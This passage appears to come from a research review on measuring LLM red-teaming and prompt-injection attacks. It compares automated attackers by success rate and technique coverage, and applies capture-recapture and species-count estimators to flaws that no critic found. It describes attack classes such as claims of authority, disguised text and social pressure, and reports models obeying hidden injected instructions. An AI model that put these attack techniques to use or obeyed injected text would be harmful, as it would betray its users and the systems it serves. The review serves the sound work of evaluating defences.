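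Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method from Samvelyan and colleagues, did this for prompts that draw unsafe answers from chatbots. It keeps an archive with a cell for each combination of risk category and attack style, both defined by people in advance. It takes an attack from the archive, has a model rewrite it for a chosen cell, and keeps the new version if it works better than the attack already there. Attacks compete only within their own cell, so a modestly successful attack in a new area isn't replaced by a stronger one elsewhere. Under the diversity rewards used in training, however, a new attack still has to compete with familiar ones.

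AutoRedClaw similarly counts the samples it has collected for each combination. It periodically prompts the generator to favour combinations with few samples and avoid patterns it has already used.

In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) test every sub-technique in PIAtlas, a list of prompt injections they set out in *SoK* (2026). PIAtlas sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the hidden instruction, with six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. AutoPI adds one more sub-technique, making 132. For each scenario, a model writes an attack for each sub-technique in turn, then rewrites the failures until one works or the attempts run out.

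The table compares AutoPI with two methods that prepare before the attack. PIMiner builds a library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill trains its attacker by reinforcement learning. The target was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, working on tasks from AgentDojo.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that succeeded, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, working through the list | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, refining one known attack | 68.2% | 20 |
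| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |

The rivals' technique counts come from longer runs than their success rates do, and the extra length, if anything, favours the rivals. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority.

AutoPI's coverage depends on how finely the list divides attacks. Its full search covered all six classes, 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques. Coverage was much lower against Claude Haiku 5.5, where AutoPI broke only six of 97 scenarios and nine techniques succeeded. AutoPI could try every sub-technique on each scenario it didn't break, so the low coverage mostly reflects Haiku's resistance to the attacks.

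Scoring AutoPI against the list it searches is circular, so Damianakis and Psounis had a model label each successful attack without telling the model which attacker produced it. They also compared equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller lead than 31 to 22.

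PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI over all scenarios on a measure of how much the texts differ, which doesn't use the taxonomy. But AutoPI led on the scenarios that a standard attack hadn't already broken. AutoPI's attacks are probably more varied than its rivals', but by a smaller margin than in the headline numbers.

### Why a success rate can't replace coverage

An overall attack success rate is an average over the cells the attacker chose to try:

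success rate = Σ (n_c / N) × r_c

Here n_c is the number of attempts in cell c, N is the total number of attempts, and r_c is the success rate in that cell. A cell with no attempts adds nothing to the sum, so the overall rate would be the same whether the system fails there every time or never.

He et al. found that a higher success rate can come with fewer distinct vulnerabilities. ASPIRE normally uses one component to look for new vulnerabilities and another to develop promising ones. With only the second component, it succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, whereas with only the first it succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. With both, it succeeded in 52.4% and found 96.

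Success rate and coverage can also rank defences differently. The defence PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate from 52.4% to 42.0% on one benchmark, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. A developer who looked only at success rates would presumably choose PI-Guard, but Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities (18.8%, compared with 12.5%).

Coverage has a blind side too, because a cell with one success counts the same as a cell with a hundred. He and colleagues therefore also report how evenly the successes are spread:

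evenness = −Σ p_c ln p_c / ln K

K is the number of categories and p_c is the share of successes in category c. If 100 successes are split equally among four categories, evenness is 1. If 97 fall in one category and one in each of the others, evenness is about 0.12. Coverage is 100% in both cases.

Even as measures of how easily a system breaks, success rates are often hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, written mainly by researchers at Microsoft, considers a hypothetical case in which a new attack method succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%. The new method did better in that test, but calling it superior is a claim about attacks and systems in general. The rates support that claim only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

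Comparisons often fail the first condition because studies define success differently. The paper's analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. With attacks, the difference may be in the number of attempts. If each attempt works 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the attacker has ten tries at each request, it will succeed at least once on

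1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

of the requests. The 65% method could therefore be much weaker, attempt for attempt, than a method that succeeds 40% of the time on a single try. Rates also stop being comparable if one study uses milder requests or gives the attacker more information about the target.

The second condition fails when the judge is wrong about which attacks succeeded, for example because it only searches for certain words. Running more attacks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

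*ASPIRE* makes the kind of comparison the Microsoft researchers warn about. It reports a success rate of up to 54.1% for its own attacker and at most 0.7% for three rivals. But He and colleagues note that the two published rivals only optimised attacks for the benchmark's fixed tasks, whereas ASPIRE could choose the harm, the location and the user's request. The gap shows that this freedom helps a lot, but not that ASPIRE would be anywhere near 50 points better at the rivals' task.

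### Do narrow attacks make narrow defences?

Damianakis and Psounis argue that coverage matters for defence as well as for measurement. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so they write a model's robustness as

robustness = min_c R_c

where R_c is the share of scenarios in which the model withstands the best attack of class c. Leaving out the weakest class makes the model look safer than it is. Even this formula is generous, because different scenarios may fall to different classes, and then the model withstands all of them less often than it withstands the worst one.

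In an example from Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The unrestricted attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

Damianakis and Psounis also argue that variety matters for training, because developers reuse successful attacks to teach models to resist, and a repetitive set may teach a model to recognise one pattern. They cite *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), in which adding attacks based mostly on two templates to the training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite Anthropic's experience with early versions of Claude Opus 5.5, in which training the models to spot instructions hidden in tool output made them more likely to obey instructions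 hidden in text that a user had pasted.

The most direct evidence they cite is *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), which found that training on a wider range of attack skills improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks even when the amount of training data stayed the same. Unlike the other examples, it separates the effect of variety from that of quantity. SecAlign, a defence trained on two simple kinds of attack, at first looked like a counterexample because it reportedly resisted stronger attacks too, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor.

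The argument is therefore plausible, and several developers seem to accept it. But Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on AutoPI's attacks, so it isn't yet known whether training on this wider range of attacks would make a model safer than training on the rivals' attacks would.

### Who writes the list?

The main weakness of all these measures is that someone has to think of the cells to include. ASPIRE reached 98.4% of the tools and all of the locations in its tests. Those percentages are meaningful because the target's own specification lists both, but no such list exists for harms and techniques.

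The grid in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* shows that even a careful list can leave a gap. None of its 507 types of attack falls in the cell for stealing information through instructions hidden in outside material, though two of the three benchmarks test that attack. The researchers call the empty cell a gap in the papers they collected, but it may also come from their sorting method, which puts each type in only one cell. Either way, anyone who used the 507 types as a checklist would have missed a well-known attack.

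Using more sources makes a list more complete. Iyer and colleagues added 106 of the 507 types themselves, from security literature and their own reasoning, because none of the 932 papers mentioned them. They also compared their collection of papers with an independent survey. The collection lacked 18 of the survey's 26 relevant papers, but their list already included the techniques in all 18. This suggests that the list covers published attacks well, but the comparison can't show how many unpublished attacks it misses.

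According to Damianakis and Psounis, the benchmarks developers usually use to test agents' defences cover only two to four of the six classes in PIAtlas. Disguised text, imitation of trusted sources and social pressure were far more common in attacks on a live defence than in curated collections.

A list written by the critic also leaves out any failure the critic can't think of, so missing that failure doesn't lower its score. Suppose a system can fail in 20 ways, and a critic lists ten of them and finds eight. It scores 80%, although it has found only 40% of the failures. A critic that listed 16 and found ten would score only 63%, despite finding more failures.

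ASPIRE combines common attack techniques with others that a model invents for the target, and it adds candidates during the search. The range of harms it achieved depended on which model ran the search. Evenness across harms was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The smaller model may have been worse at carrying out attacks as well as at inventing them, but the difference is still a reason not to let a weak model define the attack surface.

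Evidence on whether experts write better lists than models do is indirect. In *CoDefeater*, GPT-3.5 missed some of the analysts' doubts but added others they had overlooked, and *AutoRedTeamer* did best when it combined human and model attacks. These results suggest that a combined list would be better than either alone, though neither study checked its lists against failures found later.

A direct test would have experts and a model independently list the ways one system could fail, then check which list covers the real failures that follow. *Catching One in Five* came close to this with a grading scheme, which had no category for half of the confirmed patterns of behaviour. A simple precaution is to include an "other" category in every list and report how many confirmed failures fall into it. If many do, the list is missing something important, and a high coverage score is not reassuring.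 If none do, the list may be good, or the critic may have looked only for the kinds of failure it includes.

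## How can one estimate the flaws that no critic found?

If several critics work separately, the overlap between their findings can give a rough idea of how many flaws they all missed. If they keep finding the same flaws, there are probably few others that critics like them could find, but there are probably many more if each one finds mostly different flaws. A coverage grid can't give this estimate because it leaves out every failure its designers didn't think of.

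### Two critics

Biologists use this idea to estimate how many fish live in a lake, with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

Suppose one critic finds n₁ = 40 real flaws, another finds n₂ = 30, and m = 20 flaws appear on both lists. The first critic found 20 of the second critic's 30 flaws, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all N flaws, then

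m / n₂ = n₁ / N

and so

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the critics found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different flaws, so about 10 remain. One can also get 10 by multiplying the 20 flaws that only the first critic found by the 10 that only the second found, then dividing by the 20 that both found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that this method needs only these three totals, so an inspector can add up each total over many separate items.

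The estimate is valid only if the critics are independent, meaning that a flaw one critic has found is no easier for the other than any other flaw. This usually isn't true, even if the critics never see each other's work, because some flaws are easier for everyone. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and two critics each catch 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones:

| | Flaws | Found by each critic | Found by both | Found by neither |
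|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 40 | 32 | 2 |
| Subtle | 50 | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 34 | 34 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 flaws. The critics found 66, so about eight appear to remain, but the actual number is 34. Nearly all the overlap comes from obvious flaws, which makes each critic look more thorough than it is.

Two runs of the same model can find exactly the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low if both missed any. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, all three runs on each program agreed, so any two runs found the same 23 of the 24 planted flaws. Multiplying the two runs' counts and dividing by the number of flaws they share would give an estimated total of 23 × 23 / 23 = 23, which omits the flaw that every run missed.

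The estimate can also be too high. If one critic concentrates on a paper's main text and another on its appendix, few of their findings will overlap, however thorough they are. Anthropic and Mozilla usually give each agent its own file to search, which is efficient but leaves almost no overlap on which to base an estimate.

False alarms also raise the estimate, because critics rarely invent the same flaw. If each critic in the first example had added ten false alarms to its list, the formula would give 50 × 40 / 20 = 100 flaws instead of 60. The estimate also rises when two critics describe one flaw in different words and nobody notices the match. So someone has to confirm the findings and match duplicates before using the formula.

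### More than two critics

With several critics, the flaws that only one or two of them found are the most informative. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the least number of flaws that all of them missed:

f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Here f₀ is the number of flaws that nobody found, f₁ the number that exactly one critic found, and f₂ the number that exactly two found. If 20 flaws turned up once and 10 turned up twice, the critics probably missed at least 400 / 20 = 20 more.

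The reasoning is short. Let λ be the average number of critics who would find a particular flaw if the whole exercise were repeated many times. With many critics, each of whom has a small chance of finding it, the number who do follows a Poisson distribution. Adding up over all the flaws, the expected counts are

f₀ = Σ e^(−λ),  f₁ = Σ λe^(−λ),  2f₂ = Σ λ²e^(−λ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then guarantees that f₁² is at most f₀ × 2f₂, which rearranges to Chao's formula. The two sides are equal only when all the flaws are equally easy to find. When some are harder to find than others, the true number of missed flaws is larger than the formula's estimate, so the formula gives a lower bound. The bound holds for expected counts, so chance can still push a single estimate above the true number.

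With only a few critics, the Poisson step is inaccurate and the formula needs an extra factor of (t − 1)/t, where t is the number of critics. Suppose four critics review the system with 50 obvious and 50 subtle flaws. On average, about 22 flaws will turn up exactly once and 15 exactly twice, so the bound is ¾ × 22² / (2 × 15), or about 12. The critics will have missed about 21. The bound is still too low, but it is much closer than with two critics, when the estimate was eight and 34 flaws were missing.

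The Good–Turing estimate answers a different question, which is how likely the next finding is to be new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it as the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once:

chance of something new ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the total number of findings, counting repeats. Any of the n findings could have come last, and the last one would have been new only if nothing else in the sample matched it. If 200 successful attacks exploit 12 weaknesses, and five of those weaknesses appear only once, the chance that the next success exploits a new one is about 5/200, or 2.5%. The estimate suits attacks drawn one at a time better than lists from a few critics, because a critic doesn't normally list the same flaw twice.

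Both estimates come from counting species. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes how the naturalist Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years. He caught 118 species once and 74 species twice. Chao's formula would give at least 118² / (2 × 74), or about 94, species that he never saw. Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. A formula that Good and Toulmin published in 1956 estimates this by alternately adding and subtracting the numbers of species caught once, twice, three times and so on (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 ...), which comes to about 75. Someone deciding whether to pay for a second round of criticism could likewise ask how many new flaws it would find.

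None of these formulas can account for flaws that the critics have no chance of finding. Such flaws add nothing to any count, so Litvak's seven omissions, which no system caught, would not affect the overlap.

### Use in inspections and fuzzing

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to decide when to stop inspecting a document. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), the method's main drawback is that it needs at least four inspectors to give suitable results. The alternative is to fit a curve to the inspection data and extrapolate, but this was less accurate.

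*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four versions of the method. The simplest treats all bugs as equally easy to find and all testers as equally skilled. The second lets bugs differ, the third lets testers differ, and the most general lets both differ. The paper cites a review in which three estimators did best, two that let bugs differ and one that lets testers differ. Its own system applies them to a stream of bug reports from a crowd of testers, treating each batch as a new catch. Model critics differ in skill and flaws differ in difficulty, so the most general version seems the most realistic, but it also requires estimating the most parameters from limited data.

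Fuzzing produces far more data, since a fuzzer may run millions of inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a captured animal whose species is whatever the input reveals about the program, such as the path it takes through the code or the memory error it triggers. A tester can then estimate how many species exist, what share of them the fuzzer has found, and how likely the next input is to reveal a new one.

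Suppose a fuzzer has covered 60% of a program's branches. Without an estimate of how many branches the fuzzer can reach, nobody knows whether the other 40% would take another week or whether no input can reach them. With the estimate, coverage can be measured as a share of the reachable branches only. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also applies the idea to planted flaws, estimating how many a testing method would catch if it ran for long enough.

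Böhme tested these estimates by running AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. This was a demanding test because AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that did something interesting, so its inputs are not a random sample. The estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer ran more inputs. This is encouraging for model critics, which also build on what they have found. But a model that reviews a paper may produce only ten results, far fewer than the millions a fuzzer can produce.

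A low chance of finding something new also applies only to the same fuzzer and detector. The curl project's record suggests that most vulnerabilities in a program may be of kinds that a memory checker can't detect, and the estimate would omit these however long the program was fuzzed with that checker.

Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is in practice unlimited rather than a fixed total, and that organisations should therefore put more effort into quick repairs and resilient systems. His main argument relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, so no procedure can list every vulnerability in every program. But this doesn't show that any particular program has an endless supply,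 and some very short programs clearly don't.

His point about definitions seems stronger. Whether something is a vulnerability depends on the rules the system is supposed to enforce, which differ between organisations and change over time. For example, answering queries from anyone on the internet is correct for some name servers and a flaw in others. The total can therefore change even if the code doesn't, as it did when curl's maintainers stopped counting far-fetched problems. A capture-recapture estimate is best understood as the number of flaws that critics like these could find and a particular judge would accept.

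### A test with 717 known issues

Checking such an estimate requires a system whose flaws are known. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, includes a suitable benchmark of 200 mathematics preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues. Most of these came from corrections that the preprints' authors made in later versions, so they are natural flaws. They include broken steps in proofs, missing conditions, faulty algorithms and claims stronger than the mathematics supports.

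Eleven models each reviewed every paper once. GPT-6 Astra found the most issues, 555 of 717 (77.4%), including 45 of the 47 serious ones. Together the models found 645 (90.0%) and missed 72, of which 57 were minor, 14 moderate and one serious.

Astra found every known issue in 92 of the 200 papers (46%), which is roughly what one would expect from its 77.4% detection rate for individual issues. The papers have an average of 3.6 issues each, and a critic with a 77.4% chance of catching each issue would catch all of them in about 40% of papers with that many. The 46% matters more to someone who needs a paper to be free of errors.

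The models' misses were far from independent. All 11 models missed the same 72 issues and found the same 32. If each model had kept its own recall but missed issues at random, we would expect all 11 to miss about 0.6 issues in common across the whole benchmark and to find about 0.06 in common. These expected figures are not in the K2 report, but can be calculated by multiplying together the models' rates from its table of results.

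The report's totals also allow a rough test of the two-critic formula. Take Astra as one critic and the six open-weight models, which found 526 issues between them, as the other. Since all the models together found only 645, these two critics must have shared at least 555 + 526 − 645 = 436. The formula then gives at most

555 × 526 / 436 ≈ 670

issues, which is at least 47 too few. It would also predict that the two critics had missed at most 25, when they had missed at least 72. The error is in the direction one would expect if the same issues were hard for both.

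The 717 can't be the true total either, because it leaves out flaws that nobody has corrected yet. The benchmark also rewards models for reporting more, since it doesn't penalize false alarms. Astra made about 15 reports per paper, compared with two to seven for the others, so its longer lists may explain part of its lead.

The benchmark comes from a company with its own model among the 11 tested, so it has an interest in the results. Its model came eighth, so the test doesn't obviously favour it. But three rival models ran at a medium reasoning setting while the rest ran at their maximum, which may have added to the 72 misses. The judge was an OpenAI model, like two of the models tested, and the researchers didn't measure whether it favoured them.

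### Why models miss the same flaws

Other tests have found similar patterns. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight agents on finding vulnerabilities in proposed software changes. The best four each found about 75% of them. If their misses were independent, three agents that good would together miss less than 2%, but the top three missed about 10%. All eight together found only one more vulnerability than the top four did, and missed 23.

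A newer model may find nearly everything an older one does, and the two-critic formula then gives too low an estimate. In the same study, GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 Sol found. The formula estimates the number both missed as 58 × 4 divided by the number both found. Even if both had found only 50, the estimate would be about five, but at least 23 were left. The estimate is low because the older model's findings mostly repeat the newer one's, which makes the newer one's findings look almost complete.

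Current systems may all miss certain kinds of flaw. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested agents on 132 business-logic vulnerabilities, which let users do something that a program's business rules should forbid. Together, the agents found 63, but none of the type that the paper calls semantic-context vulnerabilities.

The same study suggests another reason overlap can mislead. Agents succeeded 40.8% of the time when they could see which software they were testing, but only 21.3% when the researchers disguised it. In many runs with visible names, the agents drew on what they already knew about the software, sometimes including its vulnerabilities. Two models that remember the same published flaw will both report it, and this overlap is no evidence of how well they would find unpublished ones.

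*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied shared errors more directly, using multiple-choice questions, and found that models often chose the same wrong answer. One pair with 97% agreement shared the same underlying language model, so their agreement was unsurprising. But another pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If critics follow the same pattern, pooling the best models will reveal fewer additional flaws than their separate scores suggest.

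*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one of them is wrong. A similar measure for critics would divide the number of flaws that both missed by the number that at least one missed. For Astra and the six open-weight models on the mathematics papers, this share is at least 26%, compared with about 14% if they had missed flaws independently.

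Agreement on a wrong answer can also mean that the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes an exam of more than 12,000 questions, 160 of which all 37 models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers, so if the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. Instead, all 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 of them did on six others. The models may share a misconception, but some of these questions may have had the wrong answer marked as correct.

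*RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of computer-chip designs, ran into this problem when an unchecked simulation made the models appear to have a blind spot they didn't have. It recommends combining different models instead of running one repeatedly, or settling disagreements by simulating the design.

Adding a person probably brings more independence than adding another model. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions, some by people and some by models, about which publications belonged in a literature review. Of the 316 publications that qualified, seven appeared in only one set, always one made by people.

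That study couldn't count the publications that all four original workflows missed, because its list of 316 included only those that at least one of them had put forward. Similarly, any answer key pooled from critics' findings omits the flaws that every critic missed. A critic that scores 90% against such a key has found 90% of what the group found, and its true recall is lower if the group missed anything.

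### What a run of failed attacks proves

Sometimes there is no overlap to analyse because every attack failed. This still puts a limit on how often attacks succeed. If each attack works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

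For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 failed attacks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of all 300 attacks failing would have been less than 5%. This doesn't mean that the true rate is likely to be 1%.

A bound of 1% is weak for a system with many users. If people made a million similar attempts, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 successes. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million failed attempts in a row.

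The 3/n bound also requires the judge to notice every success. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n, because the recorded failures are then evidence only that successes the judge can recognise are rare.

Similar attempts provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose the 300 attacks are 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together. Then only ten attempts are independent, and solving the equation with n = 10 gives an upper bound of 26% instead of 1%. The attackers that Tava trained wrote increasingly similar attacks, so they would have produced a run like this against a target that resisted those attacks.

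Even with perfect independence, the bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same distribution as the test, and an opponent has no reason to draw from it. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 always works and the rest never do. A test with 300 random prompts will almost certainly find nothing, and the bound of 1% will be correct for random prompts. But an opponent who finds the working prompt can reuse it with a 100% success rate and share it with others.

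An adaptive opponent also learns from failures. Each refusal may show which wording to change, so the 301st attempt can have a much better chance than the first. The attempts of red teamers who work this way aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution either, so 3/n is at best a rough summary of their results. It would be more honest to report that "skilled attackers failed after 40 hours", though that gives no percentage.

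### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The 3/n rule counts every failed attack the same, but some come closer to succeeding than others. A model that refuses a request once may comply if someone sends the same request 1,000 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly by Anthropic researchers, uses these near misses to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

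They measure what they call a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. In practice, most of the risk often comes from a few queries that are much more likely to cause one, so the forecast has to predict the highest probabilities.

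The researchers take the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extrapolate from them. They use a result from extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the score

ψ = −log(−log p)

of the most dangerous query rises in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of queries grows. In other words, each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor.

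Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 causes a failure with probability 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁴. Testing ten times as many queries has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000, so the most dangerous query in 100,000 will cause a failure about once in 60 attempts. A test that sent each of 1,000 queries once would probably have shown no failures.

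Jones and colleagues tested the method by having a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests for help with each of several dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared the forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

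Across all the settings for the most dangerous query, 72% of the forecasts were that close, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores instead of extrapolating from the highest, underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates matter more here because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

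Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful answer, or a key word in it, because this takes little computation. Someone outside the company may not have access to those probabilities and would then have to send each query many times to estimate them. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their untuned versions, all from 2024, and it isn't clear that the straight line would fit current models as well.

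Like the 3/n rule, the forecasts require that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. The misuse experiments also covered only opponents who don't adapt. Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to allocate computation among several automated attackers as well, which made the search for failures more efficient. This is less risky than using them to certify a model as safe, because a wrong forecast only wastes some computation.
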